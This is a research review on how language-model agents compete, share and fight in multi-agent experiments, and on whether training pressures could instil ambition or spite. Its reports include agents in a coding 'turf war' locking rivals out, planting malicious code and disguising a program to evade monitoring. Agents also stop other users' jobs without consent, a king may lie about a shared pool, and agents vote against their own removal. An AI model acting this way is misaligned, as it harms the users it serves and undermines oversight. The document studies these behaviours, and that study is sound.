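Some experiments instruct an agent to be selfish. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents settle into a routine for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximize its own profit and disregard the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53.3% to 33.3%, and the harvest was divided much less equally. In one successful run, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then reduced it after the others objected.

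In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), Willis, Zhao and colleagues studied much larger groups. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to devise either selfish strategies or ones meant to benefit the group, and then to write each one as a program. The programs could play without further calls to the model, so groups could have up to 256 members.

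In the commons version of the game, each of $n$ agents takes either a modest share of the stock, $1/(2n)$, or twice as much. If all take the modest share from a full stock, half remains and the stock grows back completely, but nothing remains if all take the double share. The strategies GPT produced under group-minded instructions took the modest share 67% of the time across a wide range of situations, compared with 15% for those produced under selfish instructions.

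The researchers then simulated 512 users who each chose a model and one of the two attitudes, and who tended to copy more successful users. After 2,000 rounds of copying in groups of 64, only 19% of users still chose a group-minded strategy, and the total harvest was 15% of the way from the worst possible to the best. In groups of four, 56% chose a group-minded strategy, and the total harvest was 91% of the way to the best.

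Small groups do better partly because some of them contain no selfish members. If half of all users are group-minded, about one in 16 four-member groups consists entirely of such users, and its members do well enough that others copy them. This almost never happens in groups of 64. The copying resembles the selection among learning agents described earlier, but it changes which prompts people use rather than the models' weights.

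Even in groups of 64 with no selfish members, Gemini's group-minded strategies reached only half of the possible result. Nobody had told these agents to be greedy, so the shortfall must have come from bad strategy.

A prompt can also steer agents towards cooperation. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), Yao, Chen and Zhang had Gemini Pro agents bid for network capacity. Each agent received capacity in proportion to its bid and paid what it bid. Suppose there are two agents and the whole capacity is worth 2 to either. At the Nash equilibrium, both bid 0.5, so each gets half the capacity, worth 1, and keeps a profit of 0.5. If both bid 0.1, they get the same capacity and each keeps 0.9. But either agent could then earn 1.21 by raising its bid to about 0.35 while the other stayed at 0.1.

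The agents lowered their bids together and largely resisted this temptation. However, their prompt included an explanation that lower bids would benefit everyone, along with advice to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish high ones. When told to think only of the current round, they moved to the Nash equilibrium. When given a long-term goal without advice, they mostly changed their bids slowly. The cooperation therefore shows that the agents could follow a cooperative plan, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would have come up with one. There was also no stock to deplete, and the savings came at the expense of whoever sold the capacity.

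### One agent with more power

Almost every model sustained Borah's pool of money when all four agents were equal. In other versions of the game, based on an experiment with human players, one agent moves after the other three and sees what they took. This agent is either a "boss", who can take at most $30 a round like everyone else, or a "king", who can take everything left. In a final version, the king also announces the size of the pool to the others and may lie about it.

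| Share of runs that lasted twelve rounds | Equal agents | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only five runs, but the overall pattern is clear. Even when agents running a model had shared the pool without trouble as equals, a king running the same model often destroyed it within a few rounds.

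Taking everything left in the pool was rarely in the king's interest, even though it looks like greed. In each round, an agent earns points equal to a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains in the pool. Suppose three subjects take $15 each from a full pool of $120, leaving $75. A king that takes all $75 earns 25 points and ends the game. A king that takes $15 earns 5 points from this and 15 from the $60 left behind, and the pool doubles back to $120. If every round went this way, it would earn 240 points over twelve rounds.

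GPT-4o-mini kings took 96% of what was left on average, and the pool collapsed almost immediately, even though the same model had chosen a sustainable amount in all 50 test questions. When Borah asked them directly, all six models almost always chose a sustainable strategy over a quick grab. Scores on such tests were poor predictors of which groups would survive under a king.

In the surviving runs that Borah shows in detail for GPT-4o and o3, the kings showed a more capable kind of self-interest. They took little for most of the game and a large share in the last round, when there were no later rounds to save the stock for. The prompt stated how many rounds remained.

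Power also lets a mistake do more damage. A boss can remove only $30 from the pool, while a king can empty it alone. GPT-5 succeeded every time as a boss and failed every time as a king. This could be because a king faces greater temptation, or simply because the group lost the limit that had protected it from a bad decision.

### One agent for every user

AI agents may serve users who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of agents, each serving a different user, with a single "coordinator" that serves all the users. In the most relevant of its four environments, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight AI-model budget that was too small for all the work they wanted done. The researchers indicated in their requests how important each job was, and unfinished work could be worth little or nothing.

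Across the scenarios in this environment, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for a coordinator using the same model. Without messages, the teams achieved 7%. The coordinator fell 36 percentage points short of the optimum, so about half of the messaging teams' 70-point shortfall would probably have occurred with a single agent too.

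Much of the rest came from inaction and waste. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Larger teams also tended to score lower when they spent more on jobs that never finished. No agent seems to have taken responsibility for deciding which jobs came first. When the researchers added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the coordinator.

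GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. The agents may have been freeing resources for more valuable work, though the affected users may have objected.

In the other environments, agents sometimes caused harm by being too polite or too hasty. In a fully booked clinic, an urgent patient could get an appointment only if an agent moved a routine one. Claude agents often offered the urgent patient a later date or general advice instead. Firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on relevant information from other callers raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

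In a third environment, agents placed group orders and made travel bookings, and one user had a special request. The agent that completed the order or booking often did so before reading the messages about this request. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 runs with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% honoured the request, compared with 45.5% when they reran them without the rule. An agent that has not read a message may look selfish to the sender, but a small change to the software can correct much of the problem.

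### Laws that agents wrote and then rejected

Human communities have often protected shared resources by making rules for their use. Rehm let the agents in the harsher fishery do the same. After each harvest, they could propose laws as short computer programs that set catch limits, moved fish between accounts, or expelled members. The system tested each proposal on a copy of the game, showed the agents its likely effects, and put it to a majority vote.

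When the lake was abundant, 75.0% of groups reached the end without starvation if they made laws, compared with 52.5% if they didn't. The benefit is uncertain because the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the experiment's six comparisons.

In the harshest version, the lake's capacity gradually fell to 56, enough for a sustainable harvest of 28. Five agents needed 35, so the lake could eventually feed only four. The group could survive by saving fish early and sharing them later, or by expelling an agent. No group avoided starvation without laws, while 2.5% of groups with laws did.

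The agents proposed expulsion but rarely approved it. Across all versions of the lake, 16.9% of the 2,171 proposals were bills whose preview named someone to be removed, but only 1.6% of these bills passed. In the harshest version, agents that a bill would have removed voted for it 6% of the time, and those it would have spared voted for it 18% of the time. Self-preservation can explain the low support among agents facing removal, but not among those who would have been spared.

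Rejecting these bills was not always a mistake. Of the 118 bills that named victims in the harshest version, 91 would have expelled at least two agents at once. Expelling one would have been enough if the lake was full, although an overfished lake might not have fed the remaining four.

The way the system presented a law strongly affected the vote. Rehm asked models to vote on slightly different versions of one law. When the preview named an agent that would be removed at once, 8% of votes were in favour. When the removal would happen only in some later crisis, so that the preview named nobody, 55% were. Voters had generally noticed the removal, since two-thirds of their explanations mentioned it when they saw a summary of the law, and 80% did when they had only the full program to read.

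A single sentence in the prompt could also sharply change how often agents agreed to leave. On a similar ballot under the harshest conditions, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. They accepted it 91% of the time after a reminder of their duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time when told to act in their own interest. Swings this large make it hard to conclude that these models have a stable wish to survive or a stable generosity.

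Extra resources helped groups more than the power to expel members. When groups started with a community reserve of 100 units, 27.5% avoided starvation, and nearly all of these kept all five members. Groups whose agents had more time to reason avoided starvation at the same rate, but every group that did so had expelled someone.

### Greed or error

Overharvesting counts as greed only if the agent understands how its catch will harm the others and takes more anyway because it gains by doing so. Most of the early GovSim groups do not fit this description well, since agents that emptied the lake in the first month ended up with 20 tons instead of 120. Agents that all crowd onto one server, or never act at all, do not fit it either. The selfish strategies in the work of Willis and colleagues fit better, but those were explicitly requested. Among agents that were not explicitly asked to be selfish,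 the kings that waited until the last round to take a large share come closest.

The most useful control would be a single agent given the same prompt, except that it alone makes every catch and keeps all the fish. If it still empties the lake, rivalry cannot be the reason, and the likely cause is poor planning or arithmetic. In a similar test in the apple orchard, a learning agent that had a small map to itself learned not to exhaust the apples. The coordinator in *Worse Together* provides a similar comparison, but it also had all the users' information, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having rivals.

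A model that conserves the lake alone but overfishes in a group may do so out of greed or because it expects others to take what it leaves. A second test could remove the second reason by replacing the other four agents with simple programs that always catch 10 tons, and telling the model so. In an announced final month with a full lake, the model could then take 60 tons instead of 10 without any risk to later harvests, so taking all 60 could not be a miscalculation about regrowth or a defence against the others.

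Overfishing could still be obedience if the agent was told to earn as much as possible. To rule this out, an experimenter could tell the agent that it needs exactly 10 tons and can neither sell nor store any more. An agent that understood this and still took 60 tons would be going beyond what its task called for. We don't need to assume this to explain any of the overfishing in GovSim.

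## Attack and sharing among language-model agents that can run out of energy

In most of the fishing experiments, agents lost income when the lake ran out of fish but kept operating, and they had no way to attack each other. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave agents a limited supply of energy and let them kill each other for it. Their agents live on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. An agent uses 1 unit of energy per step if it stands still and 2 if it moves, and it gains 50 by reaching a food square. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also give energy to a neighbour, use 150 units to create a new agent, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

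The prompt lists these rules and sets no goal, but it describes agents in biological terms. Agents "die", their age appears as "steps survived", and each receives the names of its parent and descendants. Before every move, each agent is asked for its "thoughts and feelings".

### Twenty units each and no food

In the harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. If both stand still, each lasts about 20 steps. If one kills the other, the survivor lasts about 40 steps, so their combined survival time stays the same. Killing could still look worthwhile to an agent, because the prompt mentioned food on the grid and an agent with 40 units could search twice as far for it.

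The researchers ran the test on eight models available in 2025, all now outdated. They then repeated it with one extra sentence in the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attacked | Attacked in the "game" | Shared | Shared in the "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
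| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Masumori and Ikegami do not give the number of trials, but they almost certainly ran six per condition. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, and the standard deviations they report for the number of gifts fit six trials exactly. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials, and in one of six when the prompt mentioned a game.

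Six trials can support only rough conclusions. GPT-4o's true attack rate could be anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. If the extra sentence had no effect, a gap as large as GPT-4o's would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. The difference between GPT-4o and either Claude model is stronger evidence, since it would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time if the two models had the same attack rate. But eight models make many pairs, which raises the odds that at least one pair would differ this much by chance. The zeros are also uncertain, because a model that attacked in a third of all trials would still show no attacks in six about 9% of the time.

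The paper concludes that larger models are more aggressive, but its table gives little support for this. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro under the original prompt.

### When thinking uses up energy

In that grid world, an agent could think for as long as it liked at no cost. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, charged agents for every token, or fragment of a word, that they generated. A response of $T$ tokens from a model with $S$ billion parameters cost

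$$C = 0.015\,T\sqrt{S}$$

units of energy. A thousand tokens thus cost a 4-billion-parameter model 30 units and a 9-billion-parameter model 45. Agents earned 200, 500 or 800 units by answering exam questions correctly, and those that solved the same question split the reward. An agent with no energy left shut down until another donated some.

Five small open-weight models played together for 30 rounds, and the researchers ran each version of the experiment five times. The prompt made survival the agents' primary motivation, which Masumori and Ikegami's prompt did not, and told them to maximize either their own energy or the group's total.

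No agent in the main experiment donated anything under the individual goal. Under the group goal, Google's Gemma model spent 29% of its actions on donations, and three of the others spent between 3% and 13%. Almost all donations went to the two largest models, which used the most energy and shut down in every run. The donations kept them active for longer, but Gemma, which had never shut down under the individual goal, now did so in two of five runs.

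Scarcity affected donations less than the agents' goal did. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of questions, agents with the individual goal still donated nothing, and Gemma still spent 24% of its actions on donations under the group goal. Donations stopped only when the researchers removed the extra charge for larger models. In that version, no agent ran out of energy, so none needed rescuing.

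In another version, an agent could spend 10 units to cancel the reward for one question. Agents did this only four times across all five competitive runs, and the same model did it each time. We can infer little from this about their attitude to rivals, because sabotage used up an agent's turn and earned it nothing. In Masumori and Ikegami's world, an agent could attack in addition to making its normal move, and it took all the victim's energy.

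The competitive agents did show a milder form of selfishness. Before each round, all agents recommended actions to one another. The competitive agents more often steered several others towards the same question, so that those agents would have to split the reward, while choosing something else themselves.

### Telling agents to value power

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, changed the agents' values and kept the rules the same. They put 25 copies of GPT-4o in a simulated town with three factories. Each resident starts with enough cash for about a week and needs roughly 1 unit a day to stay alive. The factories can produce at most 25 units a day between them, and a factory with $n$ workers reaches only a fraction

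$$\eta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.3(n-6)}}$$

of its capacity. If the factories were equally large and the residents spread out evenly, the town would produce about 17 units a day, enough for two thirds of them. Residents can give each other cash, propose that one factory absorb another, or attack. A successful attack kills the victim and takes all its cash, while a failed one costs nothing. Between two equally rich residents, the attacker succeeds half the time, and an attacker with 2 units more than its victim succeeds 88% of the time.

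The researchers used ten basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including power, benevolence and tradition. For each value, they wrote one prompt that promoted it and one that rejected it, and ran the town three times per condition. They then used GPT-5 to count behaviors in the logs, such as betrayal, cooperation and power-seeking.

Betrayal had a correlation of 0.87 with the prompt that promoted power and −0.87 with the one that rejected it. Without any value prompt, about 90% of the acts that GPT-5 counted as either cooperation or betrayal were cooperative. This share fell to about 70% when residents valued power, and the cooperative acts still included proposals for joint attacks. When every resident rejected benevolence, the population soon collapsed.

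Zhang and colleagues define power-seeking as pursuing control or resources beyond what short-term survival requires, which is close to what ambition means here. But they prompted residents to "pursue authority, dominance, and influence" and, in capital letters, not to act out of character, so a resident that attacked its neighbours was following instructions. The experiment shows that a paragraph of text can make GPT-4o seek power, and that this can ruin a community, but it cannot show whether the model would do so without being told to.

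Even the distinction between power-seeking and cooperation depended on stated motives. If all 25 residents worked in one merged factory, the town would produce almost 25 units a day, nearly enough for everyone. But the instructions to GPT-5 listed pushing for mergers "to control wages" as an example of power-seeking.

### A turf war without a threat to survival

Agents can also fight when none risks running out of anything. Paliskara and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three copies of one Claude model each had four hours to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, they had no indication that the others existed. Each had its own computer and access to a fourth one that held the program. Anthropic repeated this 120 times for each model.

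All the models soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They locked rivals out of their accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rivals' programs, and planted malicious code that looked like another agent's work. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

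Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting out the others by force or never reached a settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In some of those truces, an agent had first locked the others out and then reversed it. Agents that made peace typically recognised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions, cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents instead held a performance contest between the languages. One Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers then abandoned their own users' requests.

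The agents' fight over the computer shows that an ordinary office task can lead to aggression if two instructions conflict and neither agent knows why its work keeps disappearing. It is not evidence of ambition, because the agents sought control of the computer to do their task.

### Four explanations and their predictions

The attacks and gifts in these experiments could have several causes, which lead to different expectations:

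| Possible cause | If the wording changes | If the model changes | If survival is not at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns learned from human writing | Behaviour follows the kind of story the new wording resembles | Models trained on similar text behave alike | Fights still occur in situations where people write about fights |
| Instructions and framing | Behaviour follows the new instructions | Models that follow instructions well change in the same direction | Little changes while the instructions stay the same |
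| Developers' safety training | Little changes | Developers differ, and each developer's models resemble one another | Little changes |
| A drive for survival | Little changes | A model that has the drive shows it in every test | Attacks stop |

Of the possible explanations for attack and sharing, the agents' instructions have the best support. Agents that never donated under one stated goal gave until they shut down under another, and a prompt about power made the town's residents more treacherous. A prompt can also provoke attacks that it does not ask for. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a prompt told some agents to care about their own survival and reproduction. One of them decided that another agent with the same prompt was its most dangerous competitor and attacked it repeatedly, although its target never retaliated. The other agents then killed the attacker, which had no allies left.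 The effect of framing alone is less clear. The sentence about a game seems to have made GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash less aggressive, but it made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Safety training may explain why neither Claude model attacked under either prompt. But three of the four OpenAI models also never attacked, so the differences within one company were as large as those between companies. Anthropic's models differed just as much in the turf war. If safety training is the cause, its effects must vary between models. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a sharper split, in which four models from other developers threatened a subordinate agent's existence over routine office work. However, that subordinate was nearly always a Claude model, so only Anthropic's models were managing a model from their own family.

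Masumori and Ikegami favour human writing as the source of both the attacks and the sharing. People have written a great deal about hunger, rivalry and sacrifice, so when a prompt describes two starving creatures, a likely continuation is that one kills the other or they share what they have. The agents' messages fit this account. One GPT-4o agent in the simulated town told an ally "Sorry, it's just business" as it attacked, and an attacker on the grid added "No hard feelings." These are stock lines from fiction, and the attacks would have worked just as well without them. The account also covers kindness. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) raises the possibility that apparent loyalty between agents is a statistical imitation of human social behaviour.

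A language model would describe any decision in human terms, so human phrasing does not prove that the choice to attack also came from human writing. The account is also hard to test because it can explain every outcome. Players kill each other freely in much writing about games, so the account could also have explained an increase in attacks when a game was mentioned. *Emergence and amplification of survival*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the more testable claim that a model is more likely to reproduce examples of self-preservation the more of them its training text contains. The post adds that writing about AI safety is full of such examples. Researchers could compare two otherwise identical models trained with and without these texts, but none of the experiments here varied the training text.

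Of the possible explanations for the attacks, a drive for survival has the weakest support. Masumori and Ikegami argue that GPT-4o's attacks reflect a real instinct because they became rarer when the prompt called the situation a game. But a constant attack rate would have been at least as good evidence of an instinct, since a strong instinct should not depend on one sentence in the prompt. The turf war shows that agents can be aggressive without a threat to their survival. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), some models exploited humans up to 36 times per simulation even when resources were abundant, while others almost never did.

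An agent does not need a separate survival drive to avoid death. If it can earn nothing after running out of energy, it has a reason to keep some in reserve, whatever it wants the energy for. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* describes this mathematically and shows that the danger of running out can by itself make an agent prefer more or less risk.

Another of Masumori and Ikegami's tests helps check whether the same models put survival first in different situations. They told a single agent to fetch a treasure and warned it that the only route crossed poison that would soon kill it. GPT-4o obeyed in a third of trials, as a model with a survival drive might. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had killed its neighbour in half of its trials, walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had never attacked and had usually given energy away, refused to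 enter the poison as often as GPT-4o did.

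## Whether competitive training contains the pressures that shaped human ambition

If language models learn rivalry from human writing, their behaviour reflects whatever made people competitive. A common explanation is that our ancestors who gained rank left more children, who inherited some of the desire for rank. To tell whether training AI agents to compete reproduces this process or lacks the parts that mattered, we need to know how it worked in humans.

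### Rank and reproduction in small societies

*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) combined 288 results from 46 studies of foragers, gardeners, herders and farmers to measure how much rank helped men reproduce. It left out industrial societies, where contraception and modern medicine obscure the link. Each result related a measure of status (strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence) to a measure of reproductive success, such as number of wives or surviving children. The average correlation was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

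This link is weak, since status accounted for only about 4% of the differences in reproductive success. For other primates, von Rueden and Jaeggi found a correlation of about 0.66 between male rank and mating success, which they reported as 0.80 on a transformed scale that statisticians use for averaging.

Even a weak advantage can spread a trait if it lasts long enough. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a thousand has an inherited inclination to seek status, and that people with it have 2% more surviving children. If parents pass it on reliably, half the population will have it after about 350 generations, or roughly 9,000 years. Real inheritance is less reliable. As von Rueden and Jaeggi point out, sexual reproduction breaks up the combinations of genes that helped a particular man succeed, so his descendants may not do well.

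They also tested the idea that status mattered less among foragers, whose bands are often egalitarian. The figure was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for gardeners and 0.18 for farmers. It was higher for herders, at 0.29, but the difference was not statistically significant. Selection for status-seeking therefore doesn't seem to have started with farming.

Strong men, good hunters, rich men and influential men all had about the same reproductive advantage. This may help explain why people have a general desire for rank. A child who wanted rank and could learn what earned it locally might do well among hunters or herders, whereas a fixed urge to hunt would be of little use among herders.

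These results are correlations, and they cover only men. Good health, for example, could give a man both higher status and more children.

### Dominance, prestige and resistance

People can gain rank through dominance or prestige, a distinction Henrich and Gil-White (2001) draw in *The evolution of prestige*. Dominance rests on force or the threat of it, while prestige is deference that others give freely. In their account, people who copied the most successful members of their group learned better skills, and they flattered and deferred to those members to get close enough to learn. Newcomers could then see who received the most deference and start by copying them.

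Most evidence for a basic human desire for status concerns prestige. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define status as respect, admiration and voluntary deference. They conclude from a large review that people of different cultures, ages and personalities want it, and that their health and self-esteem seem to depend on it. They exclude dominance from the review and say that few scholars, if any, think people have a basic need to gain influence through fear. People grant status to someone who seems competent and willing to use that competence to help others.

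Not everyone accepts that the desire for status is basic, and several well-known lists of human motives omit it. Anderson and colleagues also suggest that a person could learn to want status within one lifetime, because high-status people receive more attention, influence and scarce resources in nearly every group. If so, reinforcement learning might instil a similar desire without selection between generations.

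Human groups have also resisted ambitious members. Nomadic foragers are very egalitarian, although both apes and most farming societies have despots. According to notes from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm argues that foragers feared being dominated, so they joined forces against anyone who tried to dominate them. Since status helped foraging men reproduce about as much as it helped farmers, this resistance may have changed how men gained rank more than it reduced the benefits of having it.

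### Five conditions

This evidence suggests five conditions that together would make competition favour a standing desire for rank or resources:

1. **Rivals want the same goods.** If there is enough for everyone, rank brings no better access to anything.
2. **Success is relative.** Evolution depends on each person's share of the next generation. Four surviving children are many if others have two, and few if others have eight. Money works similarly, since, as Anderson and colleagues note, it can earn a person status only among people who have less.
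3. **Gains accumulate.** If land, wealth or allies help a person acquire more, it pays to gather them before any particular need arises. Among foragers in western North America, men were more likely to have several wives where groups had turned fishing sites into private property.
4. **The process copies winners.** Children inherit inclinations as well as abilities, so selection can change what the next generation wants.
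5. **Settings vary widely.** A general desire has to be more useful than a few fixed tactics.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose an agent gains 3 points by controlling whatever its rivals need. One agent has a general drive for control and loses 1 point in every setting while looking for a way to get it, so it always earns 2 points overall. Another agent knows one tactic, uses it only where it works, and loses nothing elsewhere. If there is only one setting and the tactic works there, the second agent earns 3 points. If there are ten equally common settings that each require a different tactic, it averages only 0.3.

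An agent that learned all ten tactics would earn 3 points, though. The drive has an advantage only if there are too many settings to learn one by one, or if new ones keep appearing. Control also has to be useful in enough of them. If the drive helps in only one setting in four, it adds 0.75 points on average but subtracts 1, so the agent would do better without it. Training on very varied tasks can therefore discourage ambition if most of them don't reward it.

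### What each kind of training contains

The following table applies the five conditions to the experiments described earlier and to ordinary post-training, in which developers teach a single language model to complete tasks and follow instructions.

| Training | Rivals for the same goods | Relative success | Gains that accumulate | Copying of winners | Wide variety of settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
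| Gathering | Yes: two agents share the apples | No: each agent's reward is its own apple count | No: having apples does not help an agent get more | No: each network learns from its own play | No: one map and one rival |
| Commons game | Yes: twelve agents share an orchard | No: each agent's reward is its own apple count | Partly: a guarded patch keeps producing until the game resets | No: each network learns from its own play | No: each group trains on one map |
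| Hide-and-seek | Yes: both teams use the boxes and ramps | Yes: one team's gain is the other's loss | Partly: a locked box stays locked until the round ends | No: all agents share one network | Partly: the arena varies but the game does not |
| League and population training | Yes: minerals in StarCraft, flags in Capture the Flag | Yes: agents win or lose | Partly: a bigger economy supports a bigger army until the match ends | AlphaStar, no: copies serve only as opponents. Capture the Flag, yes: copies include the winner's internal rewards | Partly: many opponents but one game |
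| Multi-agent training of language models | Usually: players divide coins or other items | Yes in zero-sum games, no in sharing games | No: players cannot invest what they win | Rarely: PopuLoRA copied its best agents | Partly: at most a few dozen games, after broad earlier training |
| Ordinary single-agent post-training | No: there is usually no other agent | Only in grading: GRPO compares answers that cannot affect one another | No: each task usually starts afresh | Rarely: developers usually train one model at a time | Yes, but few tasks reward control over others |

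No form of training here fully meets all five conditions. Capture the Flag comes closest, because its agents competed directly and the method copied the winners' internal rewards. But the agents played only one game, and they couldn't keep anything they gained in a match.

Resets between matches are an important difference from human life. A StarCraft agent that ends a match with a thousand unused minerals starts the next one with no more than its opponent, so it has no reason to stockpile more than it needs to win. A farmer who ends the year with spare grain can feed more workers the next year or lend some to a neighbour. If agents in training kept their property for thousands of matches, they would have a reason to acquire resources with no immediate use.

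Prestige is also nearly absent. In Henrich and Gil-White's account, it arises because learners choose whom to learn from and defer to them in return. In population-based training, the algorithm chooses whom to copy, and the copied agent gets nothing from its imitators. The reputations in *Gossip Agents* were somewhat closer to prestige, but they followed rules written by the designers. These experiments are therefore more relevant to the desire to dominate than to the desire for admiration, although the desire for admiration has better support as a basic human motive.

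The table covers what training rewards but omits what a language model has already learned from people. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that models can acquire vengefulness and a tendency to mistake situations for zero-sum contests from human data.

### When harming a rival is worth it in itself

Of the five conditions, relative success has the most direct effect on how an agent should treat its rivals. Suppose agent A can leave agent B alone or attack it in one of two ways:

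| What A does | Points for A | Points for B | A's reward if only its own points count | A's reward if B's points are subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves B alone | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Attacks and takes some of B's food | 12 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Attacks and destroys some of B's food | 9 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

If A is rewarded only for its own points, it has a reason to take B's food but no reason to destroy it. Harming B is a means of getting food, so A should stop once doing so no longer gets it any. If the reward subtracts B's points, A does better to destroy B's food than to leave B alone, even though A loses a point by destroying it.

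More generally, suppose an agent's reward is its own score minus $\lambda$ times the average score of its $n-1$ rivals. Giving up $c$ points to take $h$ points from one rival raises its reward when

$$\frac{\lambda h}{n-1} > c$$

An agent never has a direct reason to give up some of its own reward to reduce another agent's when $\lambda = 0$, but it sometimes does when $\lambda$ is positive, though less often in large groups. Fining another agent in Harvest is an example of this trade-off.

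In a two-player zero-sum game, B's reward is always the negative of A's. A's reward minus B's is therefore twice A's reward, and maximizing one also maximizes the other. This means hide-and-seek can't show whether an agent has learned to value winning or to value the other side's failure.

Selecting only the highest scorer in a group also gives agents an incentive to harm one another, even if no agent's reward includes a rival's score. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, recommend judging agents by absolute performance instead. For example, agents A and B might each score at least 10 points if A left B alone, but both fall below 10 if A destroyed B's food. A rule that kept every agent with at least 10 points would then keep both agents in the first case and eliminate both in the second.

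### From rewarded harm to spite

Macé and colleagues use "spite" for an intrinsic motivation to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. A spiteful agent would therefore harm a rival even if it gained nothing else, so an agent that harms rivals to win is not necessarily spiteful. Spite also differs from ambition, since a spiteful agent might destroy a resource that an ambitious one would rather own.

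An agent could become spiteful if harming others reliably leads to a high score, because it could come to value the harm as well as the score. Macé and colleagues describe three other possible sources of spite.

Spite can also serve as a commitment. If others believe an agent will fight even when fighting does it great harm, they may give in to its demands. This is most useful in games like Chicken, where the best response to an opponent that always fights is to yield. The pecking orders of Rachum and colleagues fit part of this account, since they depended on agents recognising one another. But those agents could learn to fight because it earned points, without wanting to hurt anyone.

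A model could also learn spite from people. If its training examples include a person who often retaliates without benefit, a model that imitates the examples well will do the same. Human feedback can have a similar effect if raters reward vengeful answers.

Finally, a useful behaviour might spread to situations where it serves no purpose. Suppose two agents learn to cooperate under the threat that each will punish betrayal forever. If neither betrays the other, the punishment never happens, so training never tests whether it is too harsh. Either agent might then endlessly punish a later partner for one honest mistake. Human revenge may have a similar history. Macé and colleagues cite a review by Jackson and others, which found that people sometimes take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence.

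Developers could reduce these pressures by replacing some zero-sum games in training with tasks that develop the same skills, or by removing examples of pointless retaliation. But agents sometimes need to punish uncooperative behaviour, as the fining of overharvesters in Harvest showed. Macé and colleagues also acknowledge that others might offer worse deals to an AI system they believed was less spiteful, though they expect this effect to be small.

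Their argument is theoretical, and they say it is very unclear how training conditions would shape the goals of an AI system whose alignment had failed. Hammond and colleagues say it is largely unknown whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance, and whether such effects persist after further training on other tasks.

Researchers could start with a simple experiment in Gathering. They could reward one set of agents for their own apples and another for their own apples minus their rival's, then retrain both sets with plentiful apples and rewards only for their own. If the second set kept firing much longer than the first, some inclination to harm rivals would have outlasted the reward for it. The two sets would need to have fired about equally often before the change, because more practice could also make firing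 a stronger habit.

### The argument from evolutionary history

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that fears of power-hungry AI confuse intelligence with motivation. *We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science extract from one of his books, compares these fears to worrying that jet planes will one day swoop down and seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles. A passage quoted in the introduction to his *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* attributes despots to natural selection acting on "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate".

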